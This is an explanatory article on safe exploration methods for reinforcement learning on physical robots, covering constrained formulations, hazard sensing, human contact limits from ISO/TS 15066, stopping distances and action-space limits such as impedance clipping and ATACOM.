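# Safe exploration methods for reinforcement learning on physical robots

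## What it means for a robot to learn safely

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries something, receives a score, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Safe exploration is the study of how to run those trials without causing harm. The subject barely arises for a program that plays a board game, since losing does no harm. But one bad try by a robot arm, a walking robot or a drone may break the robot, damage what it touches or injure someone nearby, so safety often determines whether training can take place on the physical robot at all.

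### Trial and error with a USB plug

The state is the robot's situation at one moment, as its sensors measure it. The action is the command sent to the motors, and the reward is a number the robot receives after each step. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to success or a time limit. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms directly on hardware. In their system, the state combines camera images with the arm's readings of its own position, the action is a desired motion of the hand, and the reward is positive only when an image classifier labels the task complete.

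To find better motions, the robot has to try some that its current policy does not favour. The usual method is exploration noise, in which the network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve and the robot executes an action drawn at random from it. When there are only a few possible actions, a common alternative is to pick one at random occasionally. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such strategies do not take risk into account and may crash a hovering helicopter repeatedly.

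Inserting a USB plug is a milder case, and a useful example because several groups have trained real arms to do it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) notes that an error of 1 mm can make insertion fail consistently, and that the arm has to push to overcome friction at the socket. The policy must therefore learn to press hard in exactly the right place, which means the arm presses in the wrong places early in training.

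Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Franka arm on this task in eight minutes. The trained policy succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts, against 20 of 50 for an older method with the same training time. They also catalogued failures that occur during training. The arm can get stuck oscillating around one spot, wrong value estimates can drive it steadily away from the socket, ordinary exploration can run it into obstacles, and the plug can jam near the target. Connectors can also come loose from the gripper, as sometimes happened in *Learning on the Job* (2022) during a hand-written insertion routine, before exploration had started.

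A simulator can restore the starting state instantly and run a thousand copies that fail in parallel. When a physical robot is learning to insert a plug, somebody has to put the plug back in the gripper, since each episode needs the same start. In *eRLT* (2026), an insertion experiment, every episode begins with the connector already grasped and the arm's joints within a small random offset of a fixed pose. Damage to hardware also persists after a reset, so a bent contact changes the task for every later episode. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues add in *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) that failures often contain little information about how to improve, so the robot may crash and learn almost nothing from it.

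### Cost and the safety budget

Subtracting a penalty for excessive force from the reward does not guarantee safety, because a rough policy can still score higher than a gentle one. Suppose success earns 1 and rough handling loses 0.2. A policy that succeeds every time by ramming the plug in scores 0.8, while a gentle policy that succeeds in 70% of episodes averages 0.7. Whoever sets the penalty has to guess in advance how much harm the highest-scoring policy will still do.

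The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model in this field, avoids the guess by keeping a second number apart from the reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, a reward $r$, a cost $c$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and a distribution of starting states. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

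$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The cost might be 1 at every step on which a wrist sensor reads more than 20 newtons, and 0 otherwise. The number $d$ is the safety budget. A policy that violates the constraint is ruled out, however much reward it earns. The robot cannot compute the left-hand side of the constraint because the transition probabilities are unknown. It has to estimate that value, and the most direct way to do so is to act.

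### Three demands that all go by the name of safety

An expected cost within a budget is only one meaning of "safe", and a weak one. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank safety demands in three levels, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the common formulas relate. For a robot the main choices are these:

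- The expected total cost stays within $d$, as in the formula above.
- The probability that an episode contains any violation at all stays below a small number $\delta$: $\ \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t)\le\delta$.
- No violation occurs in any state the robot visits: $\ c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi$ at every step, with probability 1, where $\xi$ is the limit for a single step.

Two hypothetical policies show how these demands differ. Policy A exceeds the force limit for a single step in every episode. Policy B stays within the limit in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the remaining one it jams the plug and exceeds the limit for 100 steps. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so any budget on expected cost either allows both or rules out both. Both also fail the third demand. But the probability of a violation in an episode is 100% for A and 1%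 for B, so if a brief spike is enough to crack a socket, A cracks one in every episode.

Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of violation. But it also rules out policy B, which meets the 1% limit but exceeds the budget by a factor of 100. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a suitable cost can imply the probability limit, but that the two problems are not equivalent.

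Discounting weakens even that link. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 300 has a weight of about 0.05, so a policy that is certain to break something at the end of a long episode can still have a small discounted sum of violations.

It also matters whether a safety probability applies to each step or to a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues define their middle level for each time step separately. A 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step leaves about a 26% chance of at least one violation over 300 independent steps.

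Stricter safety requirements usually leave the policy with less reward. The right requirement depends on the kind of damage. A budget suits wear on a rubber fingertip, which adds up gradually, but is very poorly suited to a collision with a person.

### During training or only afterwards

Any of these demands can apply to the final policy alone or to every policy the robot runs during training. Wachi and colleagues mark whether each algorithm in their survey guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or both. Constrained policy optimization, one of the best-known methods, has neither mark. Methods built on a cumulative budget typically aim for safety at convergence and only encourage it before then. A violation during training is called transient if the final policy meets the constraint, but it can still permanently damage the socket.

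Wendl and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to every training episode: the policy used in episode $n$ must keep its expected cost within $d$, for all $n$ from 1 to $N$. The policy may perform the task poorly during training as long as it stays within this limit. Harm is still possible, because small probabilities add up over many episodes. If each episode has an independent 1% chance of a violation, 500 episodes bring five violations on average, and the chance of having none is under 1%. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), which trains a safety critic (a learned estimate of how likely an action is to end in failure), acknowledges that bounding the probability of failure limits the number of failures but does not reduce it to zero.

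"Safe reinforcement learning on a real robot" can refer to either on-robot training or a deployment test. In on-robot training, the physical robot explores and the data it gathers change the policy, whereas in a deployment test the robot runs a policy that has already finished learning. Only on-robot training tests safe exploration, because the robot is still exploring in order to learn.

Mestres and colleagues, for example, prove a guarantee about training. If the first policy is safe, the constraint violation stays small at every update with high probability, though the probability that this guarantee fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. In their hardware experiments, however, they trained policies in simulation and ran them without further learning on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The drone's collision-free flights show that the policy transferred from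 simulation to hardware, but not how many drones would have been destroyed while learning the same policy in the air. They also acknowledge that their implementation departs from some assumptions of the proofs.

The eight minutes of USB training by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, took place on the robot. But the perfect score comes from a separate evaluation after training, with the automatic interventions that had guided the arm switched off, so it measures only the final policy and excludes the jams that occurred during training.

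Some experiments combine training in simulation with training on a real robot. In *Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly* (2020), an arm trained for 500,000 steps in simulation, which took about five hours, and then for 3% as many steps on the real machine, which took about 20 minutes. Only the training on the real machine bears on safe exploration.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

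Suppose the arm has so far pressed with at most 10 newtons. In one possible workshop, the plug needs 15 newtons to go in and the socket withstands 30. In another, the socket cracks at 12. The arm's measurements so far are the same in both, so any learning rule will treat them alike. A rule that ever tries 15 newtons breaks the socket in the second workshop, and a rule that never does fails the task in the first. More computation or a better algorithm does not help, because the data don't show which workshop the arm is in.

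*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) discusses the simplest case, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions is boundlessly good, the other is boundlessly bad, and the learner can only guess which is which. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a formal version of this idea. If the actions known to be safe give no information about whether any other action is safe, a learner that respects the constraint can never try anything else, and it loses at least a fixed amount on every round compared with the best safe action.

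A robot arm bolted to a table can avoid violations by doing nothing, but a drone in mid-air cannot, so "stopping is safe" is itself a piece of prior knowledge. Liaw and Plaut prove that even when a learner can safely abstain, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss shrinks towards zero if every situation is far from the familiar ones.

Every guarantee in the field thus rests on something the designers supplied. The main forms are as follows.

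A model predicts what an action will do, but it need not be exact. Wendl and colleagues describe a simulator with a bound on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real behaviour. If the bound is right, a policy that is safe for every behaviour within it is also safe on the robot.

A robot can explore safely from a known safe starting point, such as controller gains that engineers have already run without trouble, if similar actions have similar results. This assumption is called smoothness. Suppose pushing at 10 mm/s produced 12 newtons of force, the limit is 20 newtons, and the force changes by at most 2 newtons for each 1 mm/s change in speed. Every speed up to 14 mm/s is then safe, including speeds the robot has never tried. Each new measurement can extend this range. The assumption seems weakest during physical contact, because force jumps when a plug meets metal.

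A robot can learn what is dangerous from records of past failures. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeExplorer* that a dataset of past experience spares the robot new falls, but that collecting it involved failures. A robot without such records can gather them itself. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), the learner identifies every unsafe action in finite expected time, but it learns from a damage signal and so must incur some damage first.

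A learner can start from a cautious policy, which does the task badly but safely. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that if this policy is strictly inside the budget, the learner can, with high probability, avoid exceeding the budget throughout training. If all that is known is that such a policy exists, the learner can keep the total excess bounded, but not at zero. García and Fernández warn that later exploration can still reach states that the initial knowledge did not cover, so a cautious start is not enough by itself. In the system of Luo and colleagues, a human operator can fill that gap by taking over the arm at any moment, but this requires someone to watch the robot.

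### Where the methods act

A robot's control loop is the cycle of reading sensors, choosing an action and executing it. Safety methods enter it at different points.

Limits on the action space remove dangerous commands before the policy chooses one. Luo and colleagues stress that the low-level controller under the policy must be safe enough for random actions. A safety filter checks each command the policy proposes against a model and changes it if necessary. A safety critic can do the checking when no model is available. A recovery policy takes control once the robot comes near danger and keeps it for as many steps as it needs to bring the robot back to safety.

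Other methods act between episodes. Constrained policy optimization methods change the policy update so that the next policy should respect the safety budget. Mestres and colleagues point out that a filter can guarantee the safety of each step but does not by itself find the best policy under the constraint, while most constrained updates seek that policy without guaranteeing safety during training. Safe Bayesian optimization keeps the controller's structure fixed and tunes its parameters between trials, but in practice it can tune only a few.

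A conservative policy prior can serve as the starting point for training on the robot. In the method of Wendl and colleagues, it also takes control whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost would reach the budget.

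## How hazards are defined and sensed on a robot

On a physical robot, designers have to write a rule that computes the cost in a constrained Markov decision process from sensor readings. No sensor directly detects a cracked socket, so on an arm the rule has to use joint encoder readings, motor currents, and perhaps data from a wrist force sensor and a camera or two.

Hazards are easy to detect in a simulator because the program already stores the position of every object and every contact between them. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) bases the cost in its simulated tasks on privileged information, meaning facts that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as whether a block has toppled. In one of these tasks, the policy also receives the exact coordinates of all three blocks. For USB insertion on a real arm, *SEVI* uses force thresholds, keep-out regions and failure labels instead. The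 policy for that task receives two camera images and the hand's pose, velocity, grip, force and torque, but no coordinates for the socket or the cable. Violation counts from simulation therefore don't reflect how hard violations are to detect on a real robot.

### What a robot can measure

Limits on the robot's joints are the easiest to check. Encoders give the joint angles, successive readings give the speeds, and motor current gives a rough value for torque. Checking a keep-out zone takes little more, since the hand's position can be calculated from the joint angles and the arm's geometry. The cost function returns 1 whenever the hand is inside a forbidden box. This works for a motherboard screwed to the table but not for a moving object, and it misses an elbow that swings into the box. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls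 for monitoring individual joints as well as the tool where the hazard requires it.

A force threshold works similarly, but a wrist sensor measures only loads beyond the wrist, so its reading may not change if the forearm presses against a shelf.

For a walking robot the main hazard is a fall. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot of about 7 kg, directly on hardware. Its motion sensor measures the torso's orientation, so they limited tilt to 15° forwards or backwards (pitch) and 30° sideways (roll). Their safety signal is

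$$f=\min\big(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\ 30^\circ-|\text{roll}|\big),$$

which is positive inside both limits and negative outside either. Unlike a cost of 0 or 1, it shrinks as the robot nears a limit and so gives some warning.

A robot usually needs a camera to detect hazards to other objects. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm to push objects and kick a ball, and tracked the objects with one camera, an object detector and a colour filter. If no sensor can detect a failure, a person has to watch for it and label it.

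### Contact limits for people

Some numerical limits come from a motor's data sheet and others from the designers' judgement. Ha and colleagues used the same two angles on every surface. The limits for contact with people come from ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) wrote for industrial robots. For robots that may touch a person, it sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. The values below come from the DGUV table that ISO adopted. Where a multiplier applies, a brief impact may reach twice the value for clamping.

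| Body region | Force when clamped (N) | Peak pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Multiplier for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | none |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 2 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 2 |

The pressure limits come from an experiment that measured the pressure at which 100 people began to feel pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the measured pain thresholds were at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries too slight for the lowest grade of the usual injury scale. DGUV considers the force limits and the multipliers conservative enough, but notes that more research on both was in preparation.

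A contact has to stay within both a force limit and a pressure limit, but a force sensor measures only force. If a metal edge with an area of 0.2 cm² presses on the back of a hand with 60 newtons, the force is less than half the limit, but the pressure is 300 N/cm², which exceeds the limit of 190 to 200 N/cm² for that spot.

To control a robot, the designers have to turn a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how the specification does this. The model treats the robot as a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part as a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is then

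$$\tfrac12\,\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

A spring that presses with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal at the largest permitted force gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}} .$$

Suppose the arm has an effective mass of 3 kg and the hand 1 kg. DGUV tests hand contacts with a spring of 75 N/mm, and the limit for a brief impact is 280 newtons. The formula then gives a speed limit of about 1.2 m/s. If the hand is flat against a table and cannot move away, the reduced mass $\mu$ rises from 0.75 kg to the full 3 kg and the speed limit falls to about 0.6 m/s. The lower limit of 140 newtons also applies to any clamping force that remains.

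The derivation assumes that tissue is a perfect spring and that no outside force acts during the collision, so it leaves out motors that keep pushing after contact, as they may well do in an insertion task. The arm's effective mass also depends on its posture and direction of motion, so a learning robot that tries a new posture can hit harder without moving faster. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two commercial arms down onto a measuring device and found that impact forces varied by more than 100% within the workspace.

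### What the standards leave open when a controller learns

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete industrial robot installations, incorporated most of the earlier specification (ISO, 2025). Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits moved unchanged into an annex. That annex is informative (guidance only), while the annex on separation distance is mandatory. The standard covers workplaces with adult workers and excludes consumer products, medical uses and places open to the public. The contact limits protect only people, so a robot that stays within them can still crush an object such as a USB socket.

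The revision no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO holds that only a whole application can be validated as safe for collaboration, and its definition of an application includes the workpieces and the task program. A learning robot's policy is in effect part of that program, and the policy keeps changing. The standard's scope and table of contents don't mention learning.

DGUV asks for new measurements of force and pressure after a program change. Ha and colleagues ran two training updates per control step, at about 50 steps per second, so the program changed roughly 100 times a second, too often to repeat the measurements after each change. DGUV's measuring rules suggest a solution. The test can rely on a force or speed limit only if the limit is a certified safety function. Otherwise, testers must switch it off or assume the worst case. Gentle movement learned by the policy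 therefore does not count, and the limits that protect people must be outside the policy, where training cannot change them.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These could well include a learned safety critic if a manufacturer relied on it to protect people.

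### Delay and stopping distance

Even a correct signal takes time to have an effect. At 0.5 m/s and 10 decisions per second, an arm moves 5 cm between decisions. In the worst case a hazard appears just after one decision, and the robot cannot respond until the next. Suppose the camera and its software add 50 milliseconds, during which the arm moves another 2.5 cm. Once the brakes act, an arm that slows at 5 m/s² needs a further 2.5 cm to stop. In general, the distance is

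$$d=v\,(T+\tau)+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $T$ is the time between decisions, $\tau$ the sensing delay and $a$ the deceleration. Here the total is 10 cm, so the boundary of a keep-out zone has to lie at least 10 cm in front of the object it protects.

At 5 decisions per second, roughly the rate at which Li and colleagues ran their Franka arm, the same calculation gives 15 cm. Halving the speed while keeping the original decision rate cuts the distance to about 4.4 cm, less than half the original distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A faster safety check helps only if the check was the bottleneck. The critic that Shithil and Liu trained takes 2.6 milliseconds, during which the robot travels 1.3 mm, so nearly all of the delay comes from elsewhere.

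The gap must also allow for people moving. The arm in this example takes up to 0.25 seconds to stop, and a hand reaching towards it at 1 m/s covers 25 cm in that time, which raises the required gap to 35 cm. The arm's deceleration need not be guessed, because ISO 10218-1, the standard for the robot itself, includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance (ISO, 2025).

During contact, much smaller distances matter. An arm moving forward at 10 mm/s advances only 1 mm between decisions, but if the plug and socket together have a stiffness of 20 N/mm, the force rises by 20 newtons in that time, so an arm that looked safe at one decision can reach the force limit before the next.

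A slow loop can also miss an impact. In the collision model above, contact with a free hand lasts about 10 milliseconds, so a program that reads the force sensor once every 100 milliseconds has about a 10% chance of sampling it. DGUV requires at least 1,000 measurements per second for contact tests. On a learning robot, a faster loop has to record the peak force between decisions, or the cost will often be 0 for an impact that exceeded the limit.

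### Hazards that the signal misses

Li and colleagues built a set of simulated tasks, FailureBench, around what they call intervention-requiring failures, after which a person has to step in. It has four tasks, each with its own type of failure:

- In Bounded Push, the arm pushes a puck out of the workspace, where it can no longer reach it.
- In Bounded Soccer, a ball rolls across the boundary.
- In Fragile Push Wall, the object that the arm is pushing hits a wall and counts as broken.
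- In Obstructed Push, a collision occurs with a fragile vase that stands in the way.

A simulator can detect all of these from positions and contacts. None of them involves excessive force on the robot, gradual wear or injury to a person, so a low failure count on FailureBench is weak evidence about those hazards. A correct signal can also arrive late. In the soccer task, the arm no longer controls the ball after the kick, so the cost appears well after the action that caused it.

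On the real Franka arm, Li and colleagues only assumed that the pushed object was fragile, and they counted any collision with the wall as damage. The system had no tactile sensing that could have distinguished a light collision from a hard one. Counting every collision is a sensible way to protect fragile objects, but it means the robot learned to avoid collisions and had no measure of breakage.

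Some damage builds up without any such event. Random exploration makes the motors jerk, and Ha and colleagues were concerned about wear, which their tilt signal could not detect. They therefore filtered rapid changes out of the commands. Minitaur also often got tangled in its power and data cables as it walked and turned. A limit on torso tilt does not prevent tangling, so they hung the cables from a rod above the robot. ISO notes that robot applications vary too much for any standard to list all their significant hazards.

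People can label hazards that sensors miss, but they react slowly. If a robot makes 10 decisions per second and someone presses a button half a second after a plug bends, the label is recorded five steps late. By then the arm may already be backing away, so the retreat is labeled as the violation and the harmful push as safe. A safety critic can still learn that a violation tends to follow the push, but it will also learn that retreating is dangerous. If the person never notices the bent plug, the whole episode is labeled safe.

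Cameras have a different weakness, because the arm can hide the object it is about to hit. A detector that loses sight of a vase may report its last known position or nothing. If it reports nothing, a rule that treats "nothing detected" as "nothing there" gives a cost of 0, even though the arm may be about to hit the vase. Changes to the scene can also cause errors when no object is hidden. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables in their USB task, their critic detected 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82%.

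A stand-in such as tilt can flag useful motion as hazardous and can also miss a real fall. On a soft mattress, Minitaur learned gaits that tilted the torso more than on flat ground because the feet needed more clearance, so a strict tilt limit may penalize a useful gait. A robot whose legs fold underneath it can drop to the floor with its torso level.

A policy can satisfy a constraint on the average of a safety signal even if the robot sometimes falls. Ha and colleagues, for example, required the expected value of their signal to be at least zero. If the robot stands level in nine cases out of ten, with a signal of 15°, and lies pitched over at 90° in the tenth, with a signal of −75°, the average is +6° and the policy meets the constraint.

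## Limits built into the action space

Limits on the action space work without detecting hazards, because the robot cannot execute a command that its policy cannot give. A cost signal, by contrast, can miss a hazard or register it too late. How much the limits protect depends on which quantities the policy commands.

### From torques to small displacements

The most direct action is a torque for each joint. Limiting torque does not limit a joint's speed or position, because torque changes how fast the joint turns and this effect builds up over time. For example, if a joint at rest with a rotational inertia of 0.5 kg·m² receives 5 N·m for a tenth of a second, it reaches 1 radian per second and keeps turning until another command slows it.

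Legged robots more often receive target angles. The policy chooses an angle $q^*$ for each joint, and a faster controller computes the torque

$$\tau=K_p\,(q^*-q)-K_d\,\dot q ,$$

where $q$ is the current angle and $\dot q$ the joint's speed. The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second resists motion like a damper. Repeating a command now holds the joint in place, and designers can rule out whole postures by limiting the range of $q^*$.

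In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged Unitree A1 robot entirely on hardware in this way. The policy could move the three joints of each leg by at most 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 radians (about 11°, 23° and 23°) from a default pose. Within that range, the robot could spend its first minute of training on random targets. It learned to walk in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces, including a lawn and a mattress. In simulation, the same algorithm made no progress without the limits. They also changed the default pose from the one used in the simulator to a deeper crouch, because the crouch led to fewer failures on the real robot.

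For arms, the action is often a small displacement of the hand from its current pose, which a controller converts into joint torques. If each displacement is at most 5 mm and the policy acts 10 times a second, the commanded speed cannot exceed 5 cm/s. Designers can also define a workspace box and move any target outside it back to the nearest face. A fast arm can still overshoot the target and leave the box, because the box limits only the target.

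### Making exploration less jerky

Standard exploration noise is independent at every step, so a joint may be pushed left and then right a fraction of a second later. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this noise on a humanoid robot's neck, which is moved by four tendons. They kept the force on each tendon between 10 and 40 newtons and let it change by at most 5 newtons per action, but still had to stop the experiment early because the rapid changes were damaging the tendons, which rubbed against their bearings. Both limits allow the force to switch between rising and falling at every action, and the policy acted 30 times a second.

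A low-pass filter removes such reversals by mixing each new command with the previous output:

$$y_t=(1-\alpha)\,y_{t-1}+\alpha\,a_t .$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, a sudden 10° change in the command $a_t$ moves the filtered target $y_t$ by 2° after one step and a total of 3.6° after two. The filter delays an emergency correction as much as it delays noise. It also makes the result of an action depend on earlier actions, which the standard reinforcement learning model does not allow for. In simulation, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine found that a low-pass filter slowed learning.

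*Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025) reduced the delay with a One-Euro filter, which smooths slow movements heavily and fast ones very little. In the paper's comparison, the low-pass filter kept falls low, using no filter gave the highest performance, and the One-Euro filter came close to matching both results.

Another approach is to make the noise itself smooth. Raffin and colleagues replaced independent noise with a random function of the state:

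$$a_t=\mu(s_t)+\epsilon(s_t;\theta),\qquad \theta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy's preferred action, and the robot draws the noise parameters $\theta$ once every $n$ steps. Between draws, similar states get similar noise, so the robot tries a consistent variation of its behaviour. With $n=1$ the method behaves like ordinary noise, while a very large $n$ gives too little variety in long episodes.

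On four simulated walking tasks, time-correlated noise, in which each random value stays close to the one before it, reduced the measured jerkiness of training by 40–55% but lowered the final reward by 6–16%. State-dependent noise with $n=8$ reduced jerkiness by only 15–33%, but the reward rose slightly on three of the tasks and fell by 5% on the fourth.

On the real neck, two hours of training with state-dependent noise did not damage the tendons the way independent noise had. The resulting policy was about as accurate as one trained with a low-pass filter and roughly half as jittery. The same method also trained two other robots directly on hardware, an elastic four-legged robot in about eight hours and a model car in under 30 minutes. Smooth noise doesn't prevent collisions, however, and a safety driver ended the car's episodes when it was about to crash.

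The size of the noise can also depend on the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Padalkar (2026) based it on how much human demonstrations varied at each point, so the robot explored less where people were consistent. Combined with explicit limits on the robot's state, this approach reduced spilled liquid, collisions and contact forces compared with standard methods.

### A spring with a limited stretch

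During contact, a displacement of a few millimetres can produce a large force. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software suite for training arms on hardware, deal with this in an impedance controller, which makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. It works as follows:

1. Ten times a second, the policy outputs a displacement, which sets a target pose $p_{\text{ref}}$.
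2. A thousand times a second, the controller measures the actual pose $p$ and computes the error $e=p_{\text{ref}}-p$.
3. It clips the error so that $|e|\le\Delta$.
4. It computes the force $F=k_p e+k_d\dot e+F_{\text{ff}}+F_{\text{cor}}$. The first two terms are the spring and the damper. The others are a feed-forward force and a correction for forces that arise from the arm's own motion.
5. It converts this force into joint torques.

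Suppose the stiffness $k_p$ is 1,000 N/m and the policy sets a target 10 cm below the surface of a table. Without clipping, the spring would press with 100 newtons. With $\Delta=1$ cm, it presses with

$$k_p\Delta=1000\times0.01=10\ \text{newtons},$$

however deep the target lies. If the clip applies to each axis separately, a diagonal push can reach about 17 newtons.

The damping term also affects this limit, because the clipped error could in principle jump from $-\Delta$ to $+\Delta$ within one controller cycle. Luo, Hu and colleagues therefore add $2k_d\Delta f$ to the bound, where $f$ is the control frequency. With a damping gain of 50 N·s/m, this adds 1,000 newtons. Forces near that bound are very unlikely, since a real arm cannot move 2 cm in a millisecond and the software smooths the target to avoid sudden jumps. But the 10-newton figure describes a steady push, and the force could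 briefly exceed it.

Nor does it cover impacts. In ordinary motion the damper resists the arm's speed, and at 0.2 m/s it balances the 10-newton spring, so the arm can approach at about that speed. If its effective mass is 3 kg and it hits a fixed socket with a contact stiffness of 20 N/mm, the collision model for contact with people gives a peak of

$$v\sqrt{mk}=0.2\times\sqrt{3\times20{,}000}\approx49\ \text{newtons}.$$

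This force comes from the arm's momentum, which the clip does not limit. Keeping the peak below 10 newtons would require an approach speed of about 4 cm/s.

Lowering the stiffness would also reduce the force, but the arm would then follow its target less accurately. Clipping the policy's own actions would slow the arm down. If a circuit board with fragile pins requires $\Delta=0.1$ mm, a policy that could move only 0.1 mm per action would need 100 seconds to cross 10 cm. If the controller does the clipping instead, the policy can set a distant target, and the clipped target can advance in each of the 100 control cycles between actions. The arm could then move up to 1 cm per action and cross the 10 cm in about one second. This is the best case, since a spring stretched by only 0.1 mm pulls weakly.

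A Franka arm using this controller learned to insert a circuit-board component after 20 minutes of training on the robot, and to route a cable after 31. Each final policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts. Luo, Hu and colleagues consider the clipping crucial for tasks with contact. In their controller logs, it holds back the target at a table surface but allows fast motion in free space. They report success rates and times, but not the peak forces or the number of bent pins during training. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025) reuses the controller for a policy trained in simulation, so it tests the clip during deployment.

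A fixed limit has to suit both free motion and contact. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which trains a UR3e arm to assemble industrial connectors, instead gives each axis its own force limit, which is large in free space and shrinks once a sensor measures contact. Under an idealized model of rigid contact, the force then settles at a chosen value. Because the limit shrinks only after contact begins, it cannot remove the momentum the arm already has.

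### Moving along a constraint

Clipping each axis ignores where the obstacles are, so it doesn't distinguish harmless sliding along a wall from pushing into it. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") uses known constraints to change what each action means. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) presents the method's theory and reports training a real arm with it.

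The designers first write each constraint as $k(s)\le0$. For a hand at position $x$ and a wall at $x_{\max}$, this is $k=x-x_{\max}$. ATACOM then adds a slack variable $\mu\ge0$, which measures the remaining room, so that

$$c(s,\mu)=k(s)+\mu=0 .$$

All combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The robot stays safe as long as it moves along this surface.

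The slack changes at the rate $\dot\mu=\alpha(\mu)u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is a virtual command and $\alpha(0)=0$, so the remaining room shrinks ever more slowly as it runs out. ATACOM computes the robot's command $u_s$ together with $u_\mu$:

$$\begin{bmatrix}u_s\\u_\mu\end{bmatrix}=-J_u^{\dagger}\psi-\lambda J_u^{\dagger}c+B_u u .$$

The matrix $J_u$ describes how the two commands affect the constraints, and its pseudoinverse $J_u^{\dagger}$ finds the smallest command with a desired effect. The first term cancels the drift $\psi$, which is any change in the constraints that would occur without a command, for example because an obstacle is approaching. The second term is zero while the constraints hold and pushes the robot back if it violates one. In the third term, $u$ is the policy's action, including its exploration noise, and the columns of $B_u$ are the directions tangent to the surface.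 The noise can therefore only produce movements along the surface.

For the wall, suppose that $\alpha(\mu)=\beta\mu$, that the hand's velocity equals $u_s$ and that the tangent direction has length 1. The formula then reduces to

$$u_s=\frac{\beta\mu}{\sqrt{1+(\beta\mu)^2}}\;u .$$

With $\beta=50$ per metre, the hand moves at 98% of the requested speed when it is 10 cm from the wall, at 45% when it is 1 cm away and at 5% when it is 1 mm away. ATACOM needs only matrix operations, whereas control barrier functions, a related technique, usually require solving an optimization problem at every step.

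The proof assumes known dynamics, differentiable constraints and a command that can satisfy all active constraints at once. It also treats time as continuous, so the control loop has to be fast.

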